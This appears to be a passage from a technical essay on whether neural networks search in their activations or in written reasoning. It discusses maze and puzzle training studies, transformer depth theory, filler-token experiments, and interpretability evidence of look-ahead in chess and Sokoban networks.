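| Training text | Correct paths on new mazes | Correct paths preceded by a valid A\* trace |
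|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10.0% | – |
| The maze's own trace | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's trace | 83.3% | 0.0% |

The models that wrote irrelevant searches did as well as those that wrote relevant ones, and much better on some unfamiliar types of maze. Among models trained on grids with randomly scattered walls, the model that wrote irrelevant searches solved 95.4% of cave-like mazes, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary model. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, did not restore the connection between text and answer. In the ordinary model trained on scattered walls, accuracy on new grids of that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths preceded by a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

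It is hard to see how a model could choose a path through one maze by comparing squares in another, so it must have worked out the path in its activations. The traces still helped somehow, since accuracy without them was only 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than what the text means. Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, propose that intermediate tokens work as learned additions to the prompt. In their view, training finds strings of extra tokens that make a correct answer to a given task more likely. The strings don't have to be readable, just as the strings that make a model ignore its safety training can be gibberish.

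Neither explanation implies that the models were running A\* or any other search internally. Kambhampati and colleagues argue against reading the text as reasoning, but they do not claim that the real reasoning is a search in the activations. They also grant that intermediate tokens can have a readable meaning, though they warn that users cannot rely on it. Their work removes one argument for written search but is not evidence of search in the activations.

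The maze results also contain evidence on the other side. Models trained on mazes paired with their own traces wrote a completely valid search before 97.7% of their correct answers, in a format where a single illegal step counts as failure, so they had clearly learned to write out a real search. They may have used it even though the models trained on mismatched traces managed without one, just as a person who can do a sum without paper may still use paper when it is there. In another experiment, with 50,000 training mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced different proportions of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion approached 100%. The mixture should not have hurt a model that never used the content of its traces, although having to imitate two kinds of text at once might also explain the drop.

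The maze results also conflict with the Countdown experiments, where text filled with meaningless placeholder tokens gave no benefit. A trace from another maze is much closer to relevant text than a row of placeholders is, because it still has coordinates, distances and the general form of a path-finding problem. The tasks may also differ. A maze without loops has exactly one route between two squares, so a model may be able to find it without comparing alternatives. Finding out whether large reasoning models depend on what they write requires separate tests that alter the text while the model is working.

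### A search that models failed to learn from text

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether a model trained on perfect written searches learns to carry them out. Patel wrote programs to solve nine types of puzzle from a public competition, had the programs write out their steps in words, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the results.

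Four types needed only a lookup or a direct calculation, such as converting units, and the model learned these almost perfectly. The difficult type was the cryptarithm, a puzzle of several equations in which arbitrary symbols stand for digits. The solver has to work out which symbol is which digit, what operation each operator sign stands for, and whether the numbers read forwards or backwards. No symbol can be worked out by itself, so the solver must try an assignment, test it against all the equations and go back if it fails. There are about 50 billion possible combinations.

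In the version where the examples include the operator in the question, Patel's program solved 71% of the puzzles, and many of the others were ambiguous. The trained model scored between 1% and 7%. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search, then reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes, and none of them helped.

In a line-by-line check of 100 outputs, 97–100% of the arithmetic in the main types of elimination step was right, but at best about half of the verdicts followed from it. One step required a product ending in 4. The model correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched. Patel calls this "verdict-as-token". In the training examples, the words "none matches" appeared only where nothing matched, so the model could learn to write them at the usual point without learning to check. When it later generated its own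 text, it wrote the phrase whether or not it was true.

This is good evidence for one part of the activation-based view. A network can write out candidates and calculations, then give a verdict without comparing anything, and writing out the search does not make up for a missing ability to evaluate. But the experiment does not support the idea that the activations contained a capable search. Before training, the model solved none of 50 puzzles. If a working search had been running in its activations, faulty verdicts in the text would have mattered less.

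To test whether the need to search was the obstacle, Patel also gave the model the symbol-to-digit key, so that it only had to calculate. Accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.57. With half the key it was 0.048, hardly better than with none. The test used only 42 puzzles, but the gain from the full key is too large to be due to chance.

### How far the failure generalizes

Other models failed too. Patel trained three more, with between 3 and 21 billion parameters, on the same texts, and none scored above 0.04. Two larger models, which had no extra training, also failed. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, solved one of 20 puzzles. Nemotron-Super, with 120 billion, solved none and ran out of space every time.

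However, the competition allowed only 7,680 tokens per answer, which may be too few for a model that needs to explore many dead ends. Patel did not train any of the largest models, adjusted only a small set of added weights in the others, and ran each experiment once, on a single benchmark. The results show that several models could not learn this search by imitation under these conditions, which is a much narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

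Other experiments contradict the title. The maze models learned to write valid A\* searches, and the Stream of Search model learned from written examples to explore and backtrack. In both cases, the next step depended mostly on a few numbers already written. A cryptarithm requires the model to track which assignments remain consistent with several equations, so the difficulty may depend on how much the model has to track during the search. Saparov, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a similar limit for searches on graphs, which are networks of points and connections. As the graphs grew, transformers had more trouble learning to search them, and letting the models search in text did not solve the problem.

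Patel's study had a partial success with another type of puzzle, in which the model had to find a rule that turned one string of eight bits into another. Training on texts that Patel wrote by hand gave an accuracy of about 0.05, because the texts jumped to the correct rule without showing how to find it. Training on the model's own successful attempts raised accuracy from 0.526 to 0.678. Those attempts contained only steps that the model could perform, so their verdicts were more likely to come from real comparisons.

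The team that won the competition also found a way to solve many cryptarithms. It had the model memorize a catalogue of 4,205 equation patterns with the possible solutions to each. For a new puzzle, the model recalled the possible solutions to one equation and tested them in text against the other equations. Patel concludes that models learn memorization and verification, not search. But this method is a search under the generate-and-evaluate definition, because the model recalls several candidates, tests each one and keeps whichever passes. The winning method changed where the candidates came from and made the written part short enough for the model to complete.

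### One search with divided labour

That method suggests that the search used the text and the activations together, rather than taking place in only one of them. The weights supplied candidates, the activations carried out the comparisons, and the text recorded what the model had tried. Removing any of these would have stopped the search. On this middle view, text and forward passes form one system, and asking which of them is searching is like asking whether a chess program searches in its processor or its memory.

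*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that pick out earlier results from the text so that the network can continue from them. In a counting task, such a head focuses on the words "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". Pan and colleagues compare this arrangement to a recurrent network that keeps its hidden state in text.

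To accept this, defenders of written search must concede that the network does the evaluating, so a reader sees verdicts but may not see the standard behind them. This hardly matters in the 24 puzzle, where anyone can check the arithmetic, but it matters more when a model writes that one plan is "cleaner" than another. They must also concede that the network can rule out most options before the first candidate appears in the text, and that text that looks like a search may have been written without any evaluation.

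People who place the search in the activations cannot claim that the text only records or supports it. Deleting a record would not change the result, but if the model's next proposal depends on a failure it wrote down, the text is part of how the model selects that proposal. They also cannot treat a good first guess as evidence of hidden search, since a rule of thumb could produce it, or apply the maze results to every model, because a network that can manage without relevant text may still use it when it is available.

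Models can differ in how much of the selection they do before writing and how much they do in the text, and the bit count gives a rough measure of the split. Finding a solution to the puzzle with 2, 5, 7 and 9 takes 9.9 bits of selection. A model that always writes a correct expression first has done all of it before writing, while one that tries random expressions until one works does all of it by checking them in the text. The two shares are equal at about 31 attempts. If training reduced the average from 30 attempts to three, about 3.3 bits of selection would have moved out of the text. They might have moved into a search in the activations or into a better rule of thumb, and a reader could not tell which from the shorter text.

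## How much search fits in one forward pass

A language model does a huge amount of arithmetic in each forward pass, but most of it happens in parallel. The network could in principle score thousands of candidates at once if they are independent. It is poorly suited to a search in which each attempt depends on the result of the last, because those attempts must run one after another within a fixed number of layers.

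### Depth and width

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, describes this difference with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, whose results only flow forwards. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that with one processor for every gate, the running time depends only on the depth. Depth therefore measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

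A search can need very little depth. A circuit could solve the 24 puzzle by brute force, evaluating all 7,680 expressions in parallel. Three levels of gates do the arithmetic, and a fourth compares each result with 24. Further levels then narrow the expressions to one. Each gate in these levels takes two expressions and passes on one that equals 24, if either does, so 13 levels are enough. The whole search takes 17 levels and fewer than 40,000 gates. It has candidates, scores and a selection, but it never uses a failed candidate to decide what to try next.

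On larger problems, a forward pass runs out of width before depth. The cryptarithms in Patel's experiments have about 50 billion possible combinations. A tournament among them would take only 36 rounds, but the circuit would need 50 billion copies of the part that checks a combination.

Other searches are hard to run in parallel this way. Suppose a school improves its timetable by swapping two lessons at a time and keeping each swap that helps. The fiftieth swap starts from the timetable that the first 49 produced, so the swaps have to be tried in order. The school could avoid this by scoring every possible timetable at once, but there are far too many. A forward pass has the same difficulty with any long search that builds on its own results.

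### What written tokens add

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. Theorists have used this to show that, without written reasoning, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and some gates can output the majority value of their inputs. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside this class.

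Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many ordinary problems lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. This is a basic search problem, and deciding whether some series of moves in a game leads to a win is the same problem with positions instead of places. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written steps must grow with the input length *n* for a transformer to get past this limit.

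| Written steps | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still no route-finding on one-way streets |
| About *n* | Simulate any finite automaton, a machine that updates one of a fixed set of states with each symbol it reads |
| About *n*² | Decide whether a route exists on one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

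The last three rows assume a slightly idealized transformer. Theorists have proved the limit in the first row, but the claim in the second row that route-finding is still impossible depends on an unproved conjecture.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one for the value of each gate. At each step, attention retrieves the two values that the next gate needs, the rest of the layer computes the result, and the model writes it as a token. That token enters at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again to compute the next gate. A shallow network can therefore carry out a very deep computation if it writes enough tokens.

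Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain of thought adds so little. A wide circuit can replace it with a parallel search, listing every text the model might write and keeping the one in which each token follows correctly from those before it. With two possible tokens at each step, ten steps give 1,024 texts, which is manageable, but a thousand steps give 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to search this way.

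"Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems" tested its theory by training small transformers on problems such as composing permutations, where the model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and works out the combined result. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five. With them, the models did well even with few layers. A third group of models learned to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back as input. On the serial problems, these models did much worse than those that could, so the extra training information does not fully explain the benefit of written steps.

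These results show what some transformer could do with the right weights. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead study how accurate an already trained transformer can be, whatever the training method, when its reasoning text is replaced with something that doesn't depend on the text's content, such as filler or a copy of the question. The model then has only a fixed number of passes left to produce the answer, so its accuracy can't exceed that of the best shallow circuit. He and colleagues call this limit the ceiling of the task.

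In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers were trained on rearrangement problems with known upper limits. With written steps, the models solved inputs of every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Models trained without written steps solved short inputs but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer inputs before failing.

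When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the models' accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The drop shows that these models relied on the text, but a model trained to answer directly might have kept more of its accuracy. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on these problems without written reasoning.

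### Why the proofs leave room for search

All these theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't give the input length at which a model with 60 layers fails. A fixed-depth transformer might be unable to find routes on street maps in general and still find them on every map that fits in its context.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can simulate finite automata and decide whether a graph is connected if its depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. In the rearrangement problem, this depth is enough because the model can combine neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, then pairs of the results, and so on, instead of applying them all in order. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements and 20 for a million. The paper also reports that, for automata, the depth the theory requires closely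 matches what transformers need in practice to learn the task. A model with dozens of layers could therefore have enough depth for problems that the theorems seem to rule out.

Some other problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. This is the most direct theoretical evidence against extensive hidden search, but it concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases. A network might still make decent plans in most situations by searching a little or using good heuristics.

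### Measuring the depth of actual models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a number for a particular model rather than a result about what happens as inputs grow longer. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a system can carry out between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer the readable points are the tokens, so the measure is the depth of the forward pass that produces one token.

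The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on how the programmers arranged the operations. Each gate in the circuit may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition or multiplication, or apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten levels of gates, because each level halves how many numbers are left.

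The definition also limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without this limit, any network would count as shallow, because an enormous lookup table could replace it. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so published figures are upper bounds, each based on a particular circuit.

For Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490, and only 120 of that comes from the length of the text. A longer prompt therefore adds many columns to the network but hardly any depth.

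Sheffield and colleagues count differently. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do what takes several in the other scheme. They also replace the polynomial limit on size with a fixed one of 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, their approximate formula is

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each position, *S* is the length of the text, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per position and a text of 131,072 tokens has log₂ *d* = 13 and log₂ *S* = 17. The depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160.

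The formula behind this figure gives much smaller numbers for the Gemma 3 models than the published ones, so the published bound of 6,206 for the 4B version does not show that the 60-layer model is shallower.

| Model | Layers | Bound from Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Formula of Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 1,976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 2,788 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 3,936 |
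| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 5,332 |

The formula slightly overstates the depth of these models because it assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, while most Gemma layers attend only to recent text. A detailed calculation by Sheffield and colleagues gives a depth of 1,954 for the 1B model. Within this family, the first counting method gives results slightly more than twice as high as the second. The 60-layer model is about as deep as Gemma 3 27B.

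A depth of 5,160 doesn't mean 5,160 steps of reasoning, either, because 69 of the 86 levels in each layer of the worked example depend on how many numbers the layer has to add up or combine. For search, the number of layers is easier to interpret. Each layer can fetch information from other positions once, so a 60-layer model can make at most 60 fetches in a row that each depend on the last. If proposing and scoring a candidate took four layers, which is only a guess for illustration, the model could do 15 rounds of trial and error. In written reasoning, the number of rounds is limited only by how much text the model can write.

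Depth can also come from operations that have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer twice runs a normalization procedure that repeatedly adjusts 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that this adds 12,200 levels of depth, more than everything else on the longest path combined. The procedure has no learned weights, so it can't carry out hidden planning, and they regard the high score as a flaw in their definition.

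Among open models that reason in text, one analysis finds none with a depth above 17,000. It estimates that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass. On that trend, a model with sixteen times as many active parameters would be only twice as deep, so scaling up ordinary transformers adds far more width than depth. Designs that feed activations back into the network can escape this pattern.

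### A one-day test of search with and without writing

In 2024, a researcher spent one day testing whether two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, could search without writing. The task was to choose from a list of labelled pairs, each made up of an index and a short list of digits. In programming notation, the model had to find the pair with the largest value of digits[idx], the digit at the given index, counting from zero. For example:

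- A has index 2 and digits 3, 2, 1, so its value is 1.
- B has index 0 and digits 2, 1, 3, so its value is 2.
- C has index 1 and digits 2, 3, 1, so its value is 3, and C is the right answer.

The digits always formed a shuffled list with one digit per pair, and there was never a tie. The researcher tested the models in three conditions. In the first, the models explained their reasoning before answering. In the other two, they had to reply with a single letter, and the instructions came before the list in one and after it in the other.

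The order matters because a column of activations can only use what comes before it in the text. If the instructions come first, the model can compute each pair's value while processing that pair, and only has to compare the values at the end. If the instructions come last, the model processes the list without them, so it must compute and compare all the values in the few positions that remain.

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo both did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came first, but GPT-3.5-turbo had none. Neither model succeeded if the instructions came last. A commenter on the results found a similar effect when GPT-3.5-turbo had to apply a permutation repeatedly, with the model doing better if the instructions came first.

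The third condition is weaker evidence against hidden search than it seems. The researcher also asked the models for the value of a single pair, which required no comparison, and GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly on this when the instructions came last. It may have failed the comparisons because it couldn't look up a digit from memory, in which case the experiment hardly tested its ability to compare candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo did better than GPT-4-turbo on these single lookups, which the researcher could not explain.

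The task also supplied the candidates, so it tested evaluation and selection but not generation. The researcher had not tuned the prompts, and both models are now several generations old. The results are useful mainly for showing that direct answers can depend heavily on where in the text a model can do the computation.

### One scoring circuit or many

The researcher also gave an argument, credited to a colleague, that applies to newer models too. Within one token position, the activations pass through each layer's weights only once. To score several candidates in parallel, the network needs a separate copy of the scoring circuit for each. For all the expressions in the 24 puzzle, that means 7,680 copies. Scoring them one after another would also take a new copy for each round, because layers don't share weights.

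If each candidate has its own position, the network needs only one copy of the circuit that processes candidates, because it applies the same weights at every position. A search spread over many positions therefore needs far fewer weights than one confined to a single position, and is presumably easier to learn in training.

The argument depends on how much computation each candidate needs, which can be small when the scoring is simple. The last step of every transformer scores many options from one column, since it multiplies the final activations by a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. With 151,936 tokens and 2,048 numbers per position, this takes about 311 million weights. So many rows are practical because each computes only a single dot product. Giving every candidate a circuit that checks a proof or predicts an opponent's reply would take far more computation.

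In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) append blank tokens to the input and let each position stand for one possible assignment of values to a set of variables. With *k* variables that can each take *n* values, *n*ᵏ blanks cover every combination. The network checks all the assignments together with the same weights, so the blanks add width but no depth. A later step can then establish whether any assignment passed. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a slightly idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ with this method.

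Training can find solutions of this sort, at least on suitable tasks. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), small transformers learned to solve certain problems perfectly when they had meaningless filler tokens before the answer, but could not solve them without the filler. In these problems, the model could use the filler positions to enumerate possible values. Filler still cannot replace written reasoning in general. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) distinguishes pauses, which widen the computation, from written tokens that the model reads back, which make it deeper.

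The columns of an ordinary prompt could serve the same purpose, but whether models use them in this way is an empirical matter.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

In earlier experiments, filler tokens did not help language models released before 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that they do help many later models. Greenblatt had the models answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning, and compared the results with those from prompts that repeated the problem or added filler, such as counting from 1 to 300, before the answer.

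On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% when the prompt stated the problem once, 51.2% when it stated the problem five times, and 51.0% with a count to 300 added. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, the model's accuracy rose from 46.2% to 60.4% when the prompt stated the problem ten times.

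GPT-4 gained almost nothing from either method. Google's Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem, but counting to 100 lowered it to 31.8%. Very long filler often made results worse. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable improvement, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

Repeating a problem may help for the same reason that putting instructions first does. Many mathematics problems end with the question, so a model processes the facts before it reaches the question. In the second copy, every column can take the question into account. Filler adds no information, but its columns can hold further calculations. Greenblatt's results don't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the extra tokens help with anything besides arithmetic.

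To judge how hard the problems were, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each would take a typical student who had qualified for AIME. When the prompt stated each problem five times, the model solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. Its time horizon for math without written reasoning, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, is therefore around 3.5 minutes. Repeating the problem raised the horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

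The number of minutes is a rough indication at best, because it comes from the tested model's own estimates, not from timing students. Greenblatt did check that success fell steadily as the estimated difficulty rose. On better-known problem sets, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without reasoning, regardless of difficulty. This pattern suggests that the model had memorized the answers, so Greenblatt excluded those sets. Some of the remaining problems could still overlap with the training text.

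Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not be using its full ability when it gives a wrong answer on such tests, since little in its training encourages it to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Fine-tuning it on similar problems might bring out that ability, but could also teach it something new. Published scores are therefore better evidence of what a model can do in one pass than of what it can't.

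### Solving a problem without searching for the answer

A student who needs three minutes for a problem may spend most of that time trying ideas that don't work. A model that answers the same problem at once need not have gone through those attempts in its activations, because the student's time only measures how difficult the problem is for a person. The model may have learned a formula that the student has to rediscover, or it may recognize the type of problem from thousands of examples.

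Two problems from Greenblatt's set show the difference. One asks in how many ways police can handcuff the eight tentacles of an octopus together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Anyone who knows this method only has to multiply. The other asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. One can generate all 90 palindromes, check each and count the eight that pass, or shorten the work with a divisibility rule. Opus 4.5 got the first problem right and the second wrong. Two problems can't establish a pattern, and the model may have used any method on either one, so even two correct answers would not have shown that it searched.

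A better test would vary the number of candidates while keeping the work of checking each one the same. If a model scored candidates at separate positions, it should handle more of them when the prompt supplied more positions, up to some limit. If it tried them one after another within the layers, extra positions should help less and extra layers more. A model with a good formula might not be affected by the number of candidates. These results would narrow down the possible methods, but a correct answer can always come from a rule that the experimenter hasn't thought of, so only evidence from the activations can settle whether a particular network searches.

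## What search has been found inside networks

Researchers use three methods to look for search in a network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from the activations, such as the move a chess program will make on its next turn. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation sets an activation, or a link between two positions, to zero. Patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a slightly different input. If either change alters the output, the network was using what the activation or link carried.

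The clearest findings come from games, because an investigator knows which moves are good and what a plan would look like.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the board's 64 squares as token positions. It picks a move in one forward pass, but still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

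The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because such puzzles are more likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, its activations on h4 should affect the choice.

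To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, would lower it only to about 37%.

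An attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Researchers set the weight of this one link to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough that it would lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

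These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line of play in each puzzle and acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process they say one might call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. The network gave each line a probability of around one half. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so both lines affected its choice. The attention head in layer 12 appeared to handle each line separately, without passing information between them.

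This is the best evidence that Leela's network considers rival candidates, but it doesn't show how they compete. Probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one of two favoured moves raises the other's probability. The network may compute the support for each line separately and compare them only in the last step, when it turns its outputs into probabilities. That would still be a small case of generating and evaluating if the support for each line depends on how good its outcome is. Nobody has isolated a number that represents how good a line's outcome is and changed it without changing the line. Cruz accepts that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

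### A winning move found and then dropped

The same network sometimes finds the right move and then plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to show which move the network would choose after each layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and the final output was a knight sacrifice. Across many positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking.

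Each stage in the example matches a familiar rule of thumb, from "take a piece" to "give check", so the network might contain a stack of heuristics in which later ones override earlier ones. The stages could also look like a series of candidates that the network generates and rejects.

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. When they repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles, the effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. The look-ahead was therefore still working, and something later in the network overrode it. Most of the winning moves were forcing moves, such as checks and captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles by steering the activations against a preference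 for safe play.

The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win from a position. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the network's chosen move, and it rated the first higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. The network can therefore evaluate these moves accurately, but it evidently does not apply this evaluation to future positions when it chooses a move in one pass. In normal play, the human-written tree search makes that comparison.

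The preference for safe moves is also a standard that no developer chose. In these puzzles, the training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move. This mismatch resembles the gap between a base objective and a mesa-objective, but Sandmann and colleagues describe the preference as a learned prior, a general leaning towards moves that usually work. They do not show that the network searches for positions that satisfy this preference.

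### Rival plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards, with no built-in model of how the game works. This network is recurrent, unlike Leela's. It runs three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so a plan can develop over many more steps than in one pass through a transformer.

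Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for every square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected routes between boxes and targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, the routes became better predictions of what it later did, which is consistent with it using the extra time to improve its plan.

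They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the activation pattern that the probe associated with never going there along the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of trials that tested its own path, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of trials that tested the box's path. With random patterns, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

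These experiments show that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker. In some examples, the network seemed to plan an infeasible direct route and then replace it with a longer one, but Bush and colleagues present these examples only as qualitative evidence.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a network with the same design. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with a value for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the values represent routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the values these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

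Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the weights build and choose a route:

1. They place positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. They extend these values one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. They place negative values at obstacles. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, which removes the blocked part and lets an alternative emerge.
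4. Where two directions compete for a box on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To test the last step, they built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When they removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represents two candidate routes and has a mechanism that selects between them.

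The score is the strength of the activation. Targets raise it and obstacles lower it, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation. The network lost 0.1 points for every step during training, so a longer route should score lower, but the activations do not reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

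Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer that pursues a goal through its actions. The network meets most of the six conditions well. It has a space of possible routes, generates several and selects one, all internally. Evaluation is less clear because the candidate and its score are not separate: the same number represents both that the route moves to the right and how strongly the network favours it. But the number still functions as a score, because it rises and falls with how promising the route is and determines which route is kept.

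The explicit objective is the most debatable condition. Some channels mark the targets' locations, and the weights spread positive values from there. The researchers found no representation of the goal of having boxes on targets that is separate from this routine for drawing routes. The marked target could count as an objective in the same modest sense as the number 24 in the arithmetic puzzle, but it falls short of a general standard that the network could apply to new kinds of options.

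Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks, so the result was not an accident of one training run. It may still depend heavily on the network's design, because the memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to represent a route square by square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

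### Transformers that explore a whole graph

Saparov trained small transformers on graphs in which every link goes one way. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a route between them without writing any other steps. To find out how it did this, Saparov changed individual attention weights, recorded which ones affected the answer, and used those to reconstruct the computation on 2,000 problems.

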